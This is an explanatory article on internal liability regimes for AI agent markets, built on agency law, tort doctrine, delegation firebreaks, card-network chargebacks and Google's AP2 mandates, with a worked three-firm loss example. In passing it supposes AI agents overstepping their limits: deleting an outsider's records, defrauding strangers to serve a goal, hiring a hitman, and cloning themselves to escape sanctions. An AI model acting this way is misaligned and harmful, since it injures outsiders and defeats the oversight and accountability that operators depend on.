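# Internal liability regimes for AI agents modelled on existing law

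## What an internal liability regime for AI agents is

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal. It plans its own steps, uses tools such as web browsers, databases and payment services, and can pass parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. Liability is the obligation to answer for a loss, usually by paying for it. An internal liability regime is a set of rules within a system or market of AI agents that assigns losses and penalties to the agents or to their operators (the people and organisations that run them), separately from anything a court would order. For example, an operator might forfeit a deposit when its agent damages someone's data, and the platform might bar the agent from further jobs if it is found to have done this three times.

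"Internal liability regime" is not yet an established term. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have described parts of the idea under other names, and most of them start from existing institutions: the law of agency, the rules of card networks, Roman law on the dealings of slaves, bonds and insurance, and the business corporation. People have long used private rules of this sort. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that before the regulatory state existed, traders kept records of past conduct and formed clubs that could exclude people. They argue that agents will need digital institutions to structure and adjudicate their transactions.

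*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) outlines something close to an internal liability regime for agents that run on large language models. It suggests a credit system that ties refusals and sanctions to each agent's ID and lets an arbiter turn away agents that misbehave often. The proposal covers only part of what a liability regime has to do, because it includes sanctions but no compensation.

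### Ordinary liability law and law-abiding agents

Most writing on AI liability concerns ordinary law, under which courts make companies pay for harm that their AI systems cause. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this approach the stick. One of his examples is Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The passenger sued, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline responsible. When the system is an agent, more parties might have to pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task.

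Some lawyers expect existing law to be adequate for AI agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues for targeted refinements of tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract). The paper compares the difficulty of tracing causes in AI with medical malpractice, where courts already decide cases despite uncertainty about a treatment's effect. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports that most members of a working group of lawyers held a similar view, though the group expected claimants to struggle with the complexity of the systems and the number of firms involved.

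Unlike a court, an internal regime has no power over someone who never joined the market. Its advantage is that it can set terms of entry before any loss occurs, such as requiring operators to identify their agents, keep logs and perhaps deposit money.

A separate line of work aims to build agents that obey the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey it under the name legal alignment and divide it into three pathways:

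- Designers can use the content of legal rules as a target. A coding agent that builds a website would respect copyright, whether or not copyright law applies to the agent itself.
- They can adapt methods of legal interpretation. A system with a vague instruction such as "respect privacy" would look to precedents and to the purpose behind the words.
- They can treat legal concepts and institutions as a "structural blueprint". The survey's examples include the limits that agency law puts on a legal agent (a person who acts for another) when delegating work, the duty of loyalty, and the information and control rights of shareholders.

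An internal liability regime uses the method of that last pathway, but for a purpose mostly outside the field of legal alignment. Kolt and colleagues write that legal alignment is "not primarily concerned with allocating liability" and that it cannot replace regulation that imposes liability. They add that building a system to comply with the law does not absolve its developer or user. An agent can obey every statute and still delete the wrong file, and somebody then has to bear the loss. A rule that charges an operator for its agent's errors gives the operator a reason to be careful even if the agent doesn't understand the law.

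*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse illegal orders from their principals (the people or organisations on whose behalf they act). These agents would count as "legal actors", with duties but without legal personhood. The proposal has the same gap, because placing a duty on an agent that owns nothing does not settle who must compensate an injured party.

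Desai (2026) doubts that rules made for humans are the right ones to borrow. He uses agency law to identify the problems and software engineering to solve them. In client-server architectures, programs must send requests to a server that can grant or refuse them, and he argues that this handles several of the problems arguably better than the law disciplines humans. The argument is good for losses that an access control can prevent, because nobody needs a rule on who pays for a transfer that the server refused. It is weaker for mistakes that an agent makes within its permissions.

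### What liability is for

Liability deters harm because a party that expects to pay for it has a reason to take care. It also compensates the victim, as far as money can, and allocates losses. When several parties contributed to a loss, or none was at fault, a rule has to settle who bears it, and parties that know the rule in advance can price the risk, insure it or decline the work. The IMDA group named accountability, compensation and deterrence as its reasons for imposing liability, and the wish to promote innovation as a counterweight. Allocation matters most in the case the group left open, where every firm took the relevant safeguards and the agent still caused harm in a way nobody anticipated.

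One economic approach places the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. Haykel thinks this is often the developer, who controls the design, training data and safety protocols. Gabison and Xian accept that users may be unable to spot or repair a defect, but point out that providers cannot foresee every way a customer will use an agent. They therefore want courts and legislators to clarify the default rights and liabilities. Providers and users can then divide the risk by contract, which leaves much of the allocation to internal rules.

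A regime can do one of these three jobs without doing the others. A platform that fines an operator and keeps the money deters harm without compensating the victim. A no-fault fund, which is Haykel's "net", compensates quickly but may deter very little, depending on who pays into it. Deterrence is also the least certain of the three for AI agents. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not be effective on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Compensation and allocation do not depend on whether an agent responds to penalties, so a regime could be worth having even if it didn't change any agent's conduct.

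### The basic rules

Negligence is liability for carelessness. In the common-law version that IMDA describes, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, that this breach caused the loss, and that the loss is provable and not too remote. Strict liability does not require proof of fault. A manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product however careful it was, although the victim must still link the product to the harm. Strict liability spares victims a long dispute about who was careless, but according to IMDA it may create moral hazard, where parties take less care because someone else will pay for their mistakes, and may leave liability without clear limits.

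Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, such as an employer for a wrong an employee commits while doing the job. It does not normally cover the wrongs of an independent contractor, and Gabison and Xian note that courts distinguish employees from contractors by looking at the contract and the degree of control. A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting or supervising whoever does the work. On their analysis, a human who picks an unsuitable agent risks a claim for negligent selection, but once that agent starts choosing subagents, a claim for negligent supervision is more likely. If the system is too opaque to show what went wrong, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself, which brings negligence close to strict liability.

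When more than one party is liable, each owes only its own share of the loss under several liability. Under joint and several liability, each can be made to pay the whole, and a party that pays more than its share may then recover the excess from the others through a claim called contribution. Gabison and Xian observe that American courts do not favour dividing liability by how much of the harm each provider caused, because this is complex to estimate, and that they revert to joint and several liability when they cannot separate the causes.

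### Three firms and a $100,000 loss

An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Firm A runs an agent that maintains computer systems. The agent delegates a clean-up job to firm B's agent, which delegates the deletion of old files to firm C's agent. C's agent deletes records belonging to an outsider, a company that has no contract with any of the three firms, and the outsider loses $100,000. A's agent granted too much access, B's agent passed that access on without checking it, and C's agent ran the deletion without testing it first. A bears 20 per cent of the fault, B 30 per cent and C 50 per cent. A creditor could reach assets of $1 million at A, $30,000 at B and $10,000 at C. No other party is to blame, and collecting the money costs nothing.

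Under several liability, each firm owes the loss multiplied by its share of fault, and pays that amount or all its reachable assets, whichever is smaller. A owes $20,000 and pays it in full. B owes $30,000 and pays it with all its reachable assets. C owes $50,000 but has only $10,000 in reachable assets, so the victim recovers $60,000 of the $100,000 loss.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from A. A then claims contribution of $30,000 from B and $50,000 from C. B pays in full, but C has only $10,000. A gets back $40,000 and bears $60,000, three times its share of fault. Spreading C's shortfall over A and B would not help A, because B has nothing left after paying its own share.

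| Rule | Victim recovers | A bears | B bears | C bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $60,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with contribution | $100,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Liability on A alone | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |

The rule in the last row, which makes only the orchestrator (the agent that hands out the work) liable, is the simplest to administer. Gabison and Xian argue that it gives no incentive to improve the subagents. Under the other two rules, C pays only $10,000 because it is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay what it owes. The choice between those two rules only determines whether the victim or A bears the remaining $40,000.

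It does change A's conduct, though. Suppose a $35,000 check would certainly have prevented the loss. Under several liability, no firm would gain by buying the check alone, since A would save only $20,000, B $30,000 and C $10,000. The three could agree to share the cost, but A may not even know that C is involved. Under joint and several liability, A alone would save $60,000, so it has good reason to buy the check or require a firm further down the chain to do so.

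An internal regime can require a deposit before the work begins, which a court cannot do because it becomes involved only after the loss. If the market's rules had required C to deposit $50,000 before taking the work, several liability would have paid the victim in full and left A with its own $20,000. But a firm with $10,000 could not post that deposit by itself, so it would have to find a backer or turn down the work.

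### Eight questions for any regime

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), the earlier version of Kolt's article, breaks the design of a liability regime into questions, including when liability should arise and what standard of care should apply. A fuller list for rules inside a market of agents has eight questions.

1. Who can be liable? IMDA counts model developers, tool and platform providers, system builders, deployers and end users among the actors who may matter. Agents are not legal persons and, in its view, nobody can meaningfully hold them accountable. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways round this: register every agent to a human or organisation that answers for all it does, or give agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize. (The A-corp, a proposed legal entity that humans own and AI agents run, is a relative of the second.) A penalty on an agent's name alone is worth little,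 because, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns, a sanctioned agent could clone itself and acquire fresh credentials.

2. For what duty? An agent might have to stay within its instructions, ask when they are unclear, vet its subagents, or simply avoid harming anyone. Duties can also attach to points in a chain of delegation, as with a liability firebreak, where an agent must either take on all liability for what follows or stop and ask for new authority. In the invented case A's agent broke no instruction. Whether A is at fault depends on whether the rules include a duty to limit the access that an agent hands on.

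3. By what standard? The choice runs from strict liability to reasonable care, and reasonable care may vary with the job: *Governing AI Agents* suggests a higher standard for an agent built for a particular domain than for a general-purpose agent at work in the same domain. Haykel complains that the industry lacks clear standards for development and deployment, so that courts have no baseline for judging fault. A market can write its own. "Run every deletion on a copy first" is a much easier rule to apply to C than "take reasonable care".

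4. On what evidence? Srinivasan (2026) considers a chain much like the invented one, with three agents from three companies, and finds that most such systems keep no record of what passed between agents at each handoff. Without one a victim can hardly show which agent caused the harm. She would require a log of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Even a perfect log settles only the facts; IMDA treats it as a separate problem that people who agree on the facts may disagree about the blame. A regime can also shift the burden of proof, for instance by presuming fault in any operator whose agent departed from published good practice, an idea that Haykel puts forward for developers.

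5. In what shares? Srinivasan lists joint and several liability, division by fault, and a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. The victim's own fault may count as well. By Haykel's tally, four American states and the District of Columbia deny a victim all recovery for even one per cent of fault. Twelve states reduce the award in proportion, and 33 do so only up to a cut-off at or just above half. Had the outsider been 10 per cent to blame for keeping no backup, its claim would be worth $90,000 in most of the country and nothing in Virginia.

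6. Out of what assets? The shares in the invented case were exact and the victim still went $40,000 short under several liability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that some agents should have to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage they may do. The amount is a hard choice, since a requirement large enough to cover rare disasters would keep small operators out.

7. Before whom? The judge might be a court, a human arbitrator, the platform's staff or another program. Software could decide thousands of small disputes as fast as agents create them. A platform that judges its users has an awkward position, however, because Gabison and Xian think that it may itself carry some liability, depending on how much control it exercises. In a dispute over access that the platform granted, it would have an interest in blaming A, B or C.

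8. With what effect on outsiders? Ordinarily a contract binds only the parties to it and only they can enforce it, a doctrine that lawyers call privity. A, B and C can agree among themselves that C will refund A, that none of them will claim contribution, or that an arbitrator's finding on shares is final. They cannot by that agreement cap what the owner of the deleted records may claim in court, and under the same doctrine the owner generally cannot enforce the promises they made to one another. If the market wants outsiders to use its deposit fund, it has to give them a right to claim on it, and it can ask them to give up their lawsuit only in exchange for a payment they accept.

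## Agency law and liability in chains of delegation

Privity confines a contract to its parties, but a party doesn't have to make the contract in person. Agency law allows a legal agent to make contracts that bind someone else, the principal, and sometimes requires the principal to pay for wrongs the legal agent commits. A market in which AI agents buy, sell and hire for people needs rules on both points, and agency law contains rules developed over centuries.

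A market would have to adopt these rules by choice, because most lawyers think software cannot be a legal agent. The standard American summary of agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. One of its comments describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Governing AI Agents* notes that the comment includes the qualification "at present" and that several scholars disagree with it. The article uses agency law only to analyse the problems that AI agents cause.

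### The rules a market would copy

A legal agent has actual authority to take an action when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that the principal wants her to take it. This authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, so someone sent to buy a machine may normally arrange delivery too.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes. Suppose a company appoints a purchasing manager and privately forbids him to spend more than $5,000. A supplier that doesn't know about the limit can hold the company to a $20,000 order, because the company made it reasonable to trust him by giving him the title. Ratification covers deals that nobody authorised. A principal that learns the material facts and accepts the deal, for example by keeping the goods, is bound as if it had authorised the deal from the start.

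Apparent authority could cause many disputes among AI agents, because an operator can put a spending limit in private instructions that no other agent sees. A market could avoid many of them by requiring each agent to carry a credential that states its limits, which other agents would check before dealing with it.

Under the Restatement provisions set out in *Governing AI Agents*, a principal is liable for a legal agent's wrong if the conduct fell within the legal agent's actual authority or the principal later ratified it. The principal is also liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or retaining the legal agent, but only for foreseeable harm. *Governing AI Agents* questions whether this limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is hard to predict.

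An employer can be vicariously liable even for acts it prohibited, because the scope of employment can include them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the Restatement, under which an act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

By default, a legal agent may not appoint subagents. It may do so only if it reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents, or if there is an emergency in which it cannot reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. A legal agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Multi-agent AI systems, by contrast, tend to allow subagents by default. AutoGPT, an early AI agent from 2023, could create subagents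 to help with a task, and its user did not have to know what each of them was doing.

A legal agent also owes the principal a duty to take care, follow lawful instructions, pass on material facts and act loyally. Loyalty rules out taking a private profit from the principal's deals, helping the other side, competing with the principal and exploiting its confidential information. Even if an AI agent has no interests of its own, the company that built it does. If B's agent always hired its developer's subagents when better ones were available, a loyalty rule would give A a complaint against B even if each subagent had met its contract. *Governing AI Agents* mentions that such a rule could be enforced by presuming disloyalty unless the agent can explain how its actions served the user.

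### Why accountability thins out along a chain

Agency law developed around short chains of people who mostly knew one another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind consider much longer chains in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They propose a framework in which delegating a task also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability for it. In their example, a user, X, has an assistant, A, that passes work to B, which passes some of it to C, and so on down to a last agent, Y. As the chain lengthens, an "accountability vacuum" may arise, because nobody can reasonably expect X to audit an agent many steps away.

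When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A has a contract only with B and so may have no right to inspect C's work. B may also want to hide C's identity from A, and the three may use different monitoring systems. A therefore has to rely on B's signed report about C. In practice A is monitoring how well B monitors C, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify B's ability to monitor C. Each extra link makes A's knowledge depend on one more report, usually from a firm with a reason to report success.

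The agents' own behaviour can make this worse. The paper borrows the idea of a "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current AI systems comply with a request as long as it does not trigger a hard violation of their safety filters or system instructions, so a request that has drifted slightly from what the user meant can pass through several agents unquestioned. In the three-firm case, an instruction to clear out old files could travel from A to C without any agent checking whose files they were.

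Under the paper's basic rule, liability passes back up the chain one contract at a time. If an error by C, B's subcontractor, causes A a loss, A claims from B, and B then claims from C. B cannot avoid liability by blaming C. This is very close to the Restatement's rule on subagents. It works only if each firm in the chain can pay, and it provides no remedy for the outsider whose records C's agent deleted.

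### How a liability firebreak works

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that long chains may need liability firebreaks as well, which they describe as "predefined contractual stop-gaps". An agent that reaches one has two options:

1. It assumes "full, non-transitive liability" for everything that happens downstream. In effect it insures the user against the failure of any subagent.
2. It halts and asks the human principal for an updated transfer of authority.

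Irreversible tasks need stricter firebreaks. The paper's examples are deleting a database, executing a trade and sending an email outside the organisation, rather than just drafting one.

The framework also calls for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. After checking a subtask that C's agent completed, B's agent signs a credential that names both agents, the task, the date and the specification. B later submits this credential to A with its own work. A checks B's own work and then checks that B properly verified C's.

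In the three-firm case, if such a record also covered permissions, it would show that B's agent passed on A's access unchanged. B would be at fault under the paper's rule, which allows a delegating agent to pass on only the permissions that the subtask requires.

The paper's few sentences on firebreaks leave most of the design open, including who decides where they go. If every pair of firms negotiates its own, the stronger firm will probably push the liability onto the weaker one. A platform could instead set them for whole classes of task. Elsewhere the paper argues that "governance layers" must impose minimum checks on tasks such as financial transactions, because agents that compete on price and speed have a reason to skip those checks. The same reasoning favours letting the platform place the firebreaks.

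"Non-transitive" is ambiguous too. It may mean only that the liability cannot pass back to the user. If it also means that B cannot recover its money from C, it conflicts with the paper's basic rule. It is also unclear whether an outsider could rely on the undertaking, since the paper describes it as insurance for the user.

The passage's largest omission is that it does not require an agent that assumes full liability, or the firm behind it, to be able to pay. The framework has agents post a stake before they start work, but it does not link the size of that stake to the liability they assume at a firebreak.

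Halting has its own weakness. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for verification start to approve them by habit. They also warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where a human without meaningful control over the outcome is in the chain only to absorb the liability. A halt should therefore shift liability to the human only if the request explained what the agent was about to do. Ratification is a good model because it binds a principal only if they knew the material facts.

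### A firebreak at firm B

If there is a firebreak at firm B in the case of the deleted records, and B's agent takes the first option, B becomes liable for everything its agent sets in motion. If the market's rules allow the outsider to enforce this, B owes $80,000, which is its own 30 per cent of the $100,000 loss plus C's 50 per cent, but it still has only $30,000.

If the firebreak releases C, the outsider collects $20,000 from A and $30,000 from B. That is $10,000 less than the $60,000 the outsider recovered under several liability without a firebreak, because it can no longer collect C's $10,000. If B keeps a claim against C and can bring it as soon as B becomes liable, C's $10,000 reaches the outsider through B and the total returns to $60,000.

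A court might apply joint and several liability and ignore the firebreak. The outsider would then collect the full $100,000 from A, and A would claim $80,000 from B under the market's rules.

| Firebreak at B | Victim recovers | A bears | B bears | C bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, C released | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Several liability, B can claim from C | $60,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
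| Joint and several liability, C released | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability, B can claim from C | $100,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

The firebreak moves the legal obligation to B but provides no extra money to pay it. At best, the three firms end up where they would have been without it, and at worst, C keeps $10,000 at the expense of the victim or A.

It also gives B a bad reason to choose the first option. B can lose at most $30,000 whether it owes $30,000 or $80,000, so taking on C's share costs it nothing, while halting would delay the job and might lose B the fee. A firm with $80,000 to lose would buy the $35,000 check that would have prevented the loss, but the check isn't worth its price to B because it could save B at most $30,000.

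The firebreak would work much better at A. If A took on liability for the whole chain, it would owe $100,000, which it can pay, and it would spend $35,000 to avoid that. This fits the general test proposed in *Governing AI Agents*, which allocates liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to remedy it afterwards. Alternatively, the market could leave the firebreak at B but require another $50,000 of backing, such as a bond or insurance, before B's agent could take the first option. Without that backing, the agent would have to stop and ask.

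### Authority under a broad goal

The rules of a market that copies agency law also have to define what an agent has authority to do, which is difficult when the only instruction is a goal. *Governing AI Agents* takes an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. A user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the kinds of transaction the agent may enter into, the customers or the methods of marketing.

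Under the Restatement, a legal agent in this position has to make a reasonable inference about what the principal wants, and sometimes has to ask. That is sensible advice for the agent, but it gives a court or a platform little help in deciding where the agent's authority ends. Almost any sale, loan or advertisement is incidental to making $1 million. If authority extends that far, the user is liable for nearly everything the agent does. If it is read more narrowly, the user isn't liable for the agent's most surprising acts, and their victims may have nobody else to claim from.

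The article quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that a principal's liability for a legal agent's torts depends on how much control the principal has. An operator would therefore have an incentive to control its AI agent less, because doing so could reduce its liability.

Ramakrishnan tests the scope of employment with an agent whose job is to buy supplies for a party. While browsing, it defrauds a stranger in a dealing unrelated to the party. He thinks treating this fraud as within the scope of the agent's employment would greatly strain the doctrine. In another example, an agent defrauds someone to keep its user's online business profitable. That fraud serves the user's purpose, so the case for vicarious liability is far stronger. The victims' claims would depend on how broadly the user had described the task, even if both victims had lost the same amount in the same way.

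A market can make operators liable for everything their agents do under their credentials, whether or not it relates to the task. This rule is simple but harsh on an operator whose agent has been hijacked. The alternative is to define each agent's authority in detail, with approved platforms, a spending cap and a list of permitted operations. Tomašev and colleagues propose similarly precise permissions, such as read-only access to particular rows of a database.

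An agent's permissions should not also define its authority, though, because they determine what it is able to do rather than what it may do. If access counted as authority, A's mistake in granting too much access would make the deletion an authorised act and give C a defence.

### Judging an agent's care

The Restatement requires a legal agent to show the "care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". A court judging an estate agent or a stockbroker can find out how others in the trade behave. AI agents have no such settled practice, and Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can construct a substitute.

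He criticizes the proposal that developers and users should be vicariously liable when an AI system does something that would be negligent in a person. He sees little difficulty with intentional wrongs, because an agent that hires a hitman in pursuit of a goal has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Negligence is harder, because a model may produce a medical diagnosis, for example, without any reasoning that a court could follow and find unreasonable.

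Some scholars would call a model negligent if its error rate is higher than that of careful professionals at the same task. This test faces what Ramakrishnan calls the baseline problem. If nearly all competent doctors use a model, M, to diagnose a certain illness, the profession's error rate is largely M's own, so M passes the test however bad it is.

A general-purpose system may have no comparable human occupation. One of his examples is a household assistant that runs a smart home and malfunctions, burning the house down. Comparing the system with other AI agents instead requires deciding which agents to include. The class might include only agents with the same architecture, the same computing power or the same job. It might cover the model alone or the model with the software built around it. If another company wrote that software, it is hard to see why that company's work should set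 the standard for the model's developer.

A market of agents can settle some of this by decree. It could compare all the agents it admits for file deletion and publish their error rates. But the circularity returns if most of those agents run on the same model. Suppose 90 out of 100 run on a popular model that destroys a live file in one job out of 200, and the other ten run on a model that does so in one job out of 1,000. If all 100 agents do the same number of jobs, the average error rate is 0.46 per cent. An agent on the popular model, at 0.5 per cent, looks close to average even though a model with one-fifth of its error rate was available.

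*Governing AI Agents* warns that stricter standards for specialised agents might lead large developers to stop building such agents to avoid the extra liability, leaving the work to companies with fewer resources to make the agents safe.

Ramakrishnan also thinks that judging the model's conduct draws attention away from the developer's. In one of his cases, a user asks a model whether a certain mushroom is edible, is told that it is, eats one and becomes seriously ill. If the model made the answer up, a court might call it negligent. If the model took the answer from a faulty database that the developer had supplied, it may have behaved reasonably on the information it had. A developer with only vicarious liability would then owe nothing, however careless it had been about the database. Similarly, in the three-firm chain, C's agent might have acted reasonably in trusting the access it received,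 even though the people at B acted unreasonably in setting up B's agent without a check on access.

Liability rules can distort a developer's choice of precautions in the same way. A developer could keep a dangerous hacking capability from criminals by training its model to refuse suspicious requests, or by verifying the identity of everyone who wants to use the capability. If liability depends on whether the model behaved carelessly, the developer has some reason to prefer the training even where identity checks would prevent just as much misuse.

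These are strong reasons for a market not to copy vicarious liability for negligence as it stands. It could instead regulate how agents hand off tasks. The delegating agent would have to narrow the access it passes on and check the result before using it, and the receiving agent would have to ask about an ambiguous instruction. Each of these duties has a precedent in agency law or in the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, and a good log would show most breaches. An operator whose agent skipped a step would be at fault, and nobody would have to decide how a reasonable agent thinks. These rules will miss kinds of carelessness that their drafters didn't foresee, and people will still argue about whether an instruction was ambiguous.

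### Losses that negligence law does not cover

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one significant advantage. Negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid certain kinds of harm, so some victims of AI systems have no claim. He calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". For example, a shop's AI security agent might falsely imprison an innocent customer by locking the doors, because its developer never tested it properly. Under the orthodox rule, the customer could not sue the developer for negligence.

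Pure economic loss matters more to a market of agents. This is lost money that does not result from damage to the victim's property or another violation of the victim's rights. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a company that relied on it to extend credit lost money. The court denied recovery because the company had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer who carelessly releases an agent that defrauds a stranger is in the same legal position as the accountants, so under existing doctrine the stranger could not recover from the developer. Vicarious liability could fill this gap by treating the fraud as the agent's own intentional wrong and holding the principal liable for it.

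He would still rather change the law of negligence, since vicarious liability applies only to principals. A firm that tested the model, a supplier of training data or a cloud provider might have been grossly careless, but it would be implausible to call any of them the agent's principal. Vicarious liability also would not apply to a developer that had published its model for anyone to download, because the model would no longer be acting on the developer's behalf.

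Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model's behavior is much like serious human wrongdoing. He would also let a victim take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to an intentional tort or crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety.

Many of the losses that trading agents cause one another will be purely economic, such as the cost of a missed deadline or an order at the wrong price. Firms inside the market can deal with these losses by contract, and a contract is one of the relationships that take a claim outside the *Ultramares* rule. The owner of the deleted records is not party to those contracts, so its negligence claim could depend on whether a court treats the deletion as property damage or only as a loss of money. If the court treats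 it only as a loss of money, the owner's only remedy may be a right to claim on the market's own fund.

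## Payment rules for purchases made by agents

Card networks show how private rules can move losses between firms that have no contract with one another. For each purchase, a network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the cardholder, the issuing bank that supplied the card, the merchant, and the acquiring bank (the acquirer) that collects the merchant's card payments. Both banks agree to the network's rulebook when they join, and the acquirer writes the relevant parts into its contract with the merchant. The issuing bank can then pass a loss to the merchant without suing anyone, even though the two have no contract.

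### How a chargeback moves a loss

A chargeback reverses a card payment after the cardholder complains. Suppose a customer pays $200 for a coat that never arrives.

1. The customer complains to the issuing bank. If the complaint fits one of the network's categories, the bank usually credits the customer with $200 while the dispute continues.
2. The issuing bank claims the $200 from the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer takes it from the merchant.
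3. The merchant either accepts the loss or contests it with evidence, such as a delivery record.
4. If the banks still disagree, the network decides which of them bears the loss.

If the merchant has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss, so it has good reason to vet merchants and hold back some of the takings of risky ones. A market of agents could copy this by making every operator join through a sponsor. In the three-firm case, a sponsor with an acquirer's obligations would have had to pay the $40,000 that firm C could not.

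Which evidence matters depends on the complaint. Visa's rulebook (2024) covers provisional credit and "zero liability", Visa's promise that cardholders will not pay for purchases they didn't authorise. Some cardholders abuse that promise by disowning purchases they made. Visa's optional programme, Compelling Evidence 3.0, identifies purchases the cardholder took part in and helps protect the merchant from liability. In 2023 Visa estimated that its rule changes on these false claims could save small businesses more than $1 billion over five years.

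Some network rules change who bears the loss, whereas evidence only helps one side win under existing rules. When an online merchant uses a system called 3-D Secure to send a buyer to the issuing bank for an identity check, most fraud losses move from the merchant to the bank. The bank ran the check, so it pays if the check misses a fraud. Lawyers and bankers call this a liability shift.

Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35 per cent more than in 2019, according to AllMind's summary of Visa's figures. Visa can enforce its decisions cheaply because payments between the banks already pass through its settlement system. It also monitors its members, and AllMind gives thresholds of 1.5 per cent for merchants and 0.5 and 0.7 per cent for acquirers. The last resort is exclusion, a serious threat to a shop whose customers nearly all pay by card. A new market of agents would have much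 less power over its members, since an operator could take its agents elsewhere.

### The signed mandates in AP2

Chargeback categories assume that a person chose the goods and agreed to pay. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to record what a user allowed an agent to buy. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2's development as a standard will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

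AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed authorisations that nobody can alter without detection. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds:

- The Checkout Mandate covers the goods. The merchant signs the final basket, and the mandate includes a hash of it (a short code that changes if anyone changes the basket). The merchant receives this mandate as proof that the agent may buy these items.
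- The Payment Mandate covers payment for that same basket. It goes to the firm that supplies the card details, to the merchant's payment processor and, where relevant, to the card network.

A user who is present approves the final basket and signs both mandates in "closed" form. A user who will be away signs "open" mandates, which set constraints such as a budget and name the agent's cryptographic key. The agent later signs the closed mandates and presents them with the open ones. The merchant must check the basket against every constraint on the goods. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the user's consent screen must run on deterministic code, not a language model.

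In a dispute, the adjudicator recomputes the hashes and matches each mandate to its receipt. If everything matches, the documents are evidence of what the user and each firm saw. The first version of AP2 covered the common disputes, using Cart and Intent Mandates that correspond roughly to today's closed and open Checkout Mandates. The last column of the table below adds what each record leaves undecided.

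| Dispute | Evidence under AP2 | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The user disowns a genuine purchase | The user's signature on a mandate | Whether someone else controlled the device |
| The agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves | A signed basket that contains blue shoes | Whether the agent misdescribed them |
| The agent buys something outside its limits | A mismatch between the open mandate and the basket | Whether the agent's operator, the merchant or a bank pays |
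| The merchant never delivers | A mandate and a payment record, but no delivery record | Little, since an ordinary chargeback covers this |
| A fraudster takes over the account | Login signals from the time of signing | Who should have noticed |

AP2 does not shift liability. The first version presents its table of disputes as a guide to how liability could be allocated, but the table lists only evidence, and each payment network can still write its own liability contracts. Version 0.2 leaves the details of dispute resolution out of scope.

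The first version's stated preference is that accountability should nearly always fall on a user, merchant or issuing bank, and on an AI agent only when a "load bearing decision" by the agent was wrong. The list leaves out the company that runs the shopping agent, although that company is often best able to prevent a wrong choice.

A network could still build a liability shift on AP2 fairly easily, because the merchant already has a duty to check the constraints. If a merchant accepts a $120 basket when the user's limit is $100, the network could make the merchant bear the loss. This rule would work for prices but not for vaguer preferences. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000, and three kinds of seat qualify. AP2 lets the merchant decide whether to sell the cheapest or bring the user back to choose, which produces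 a signed approval but risks losing the sale.

### Visa's rules for agents

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that Visa's public rulebook now has express provisions on these transactions, including a requirement to verify identity according to Visa's specifications.

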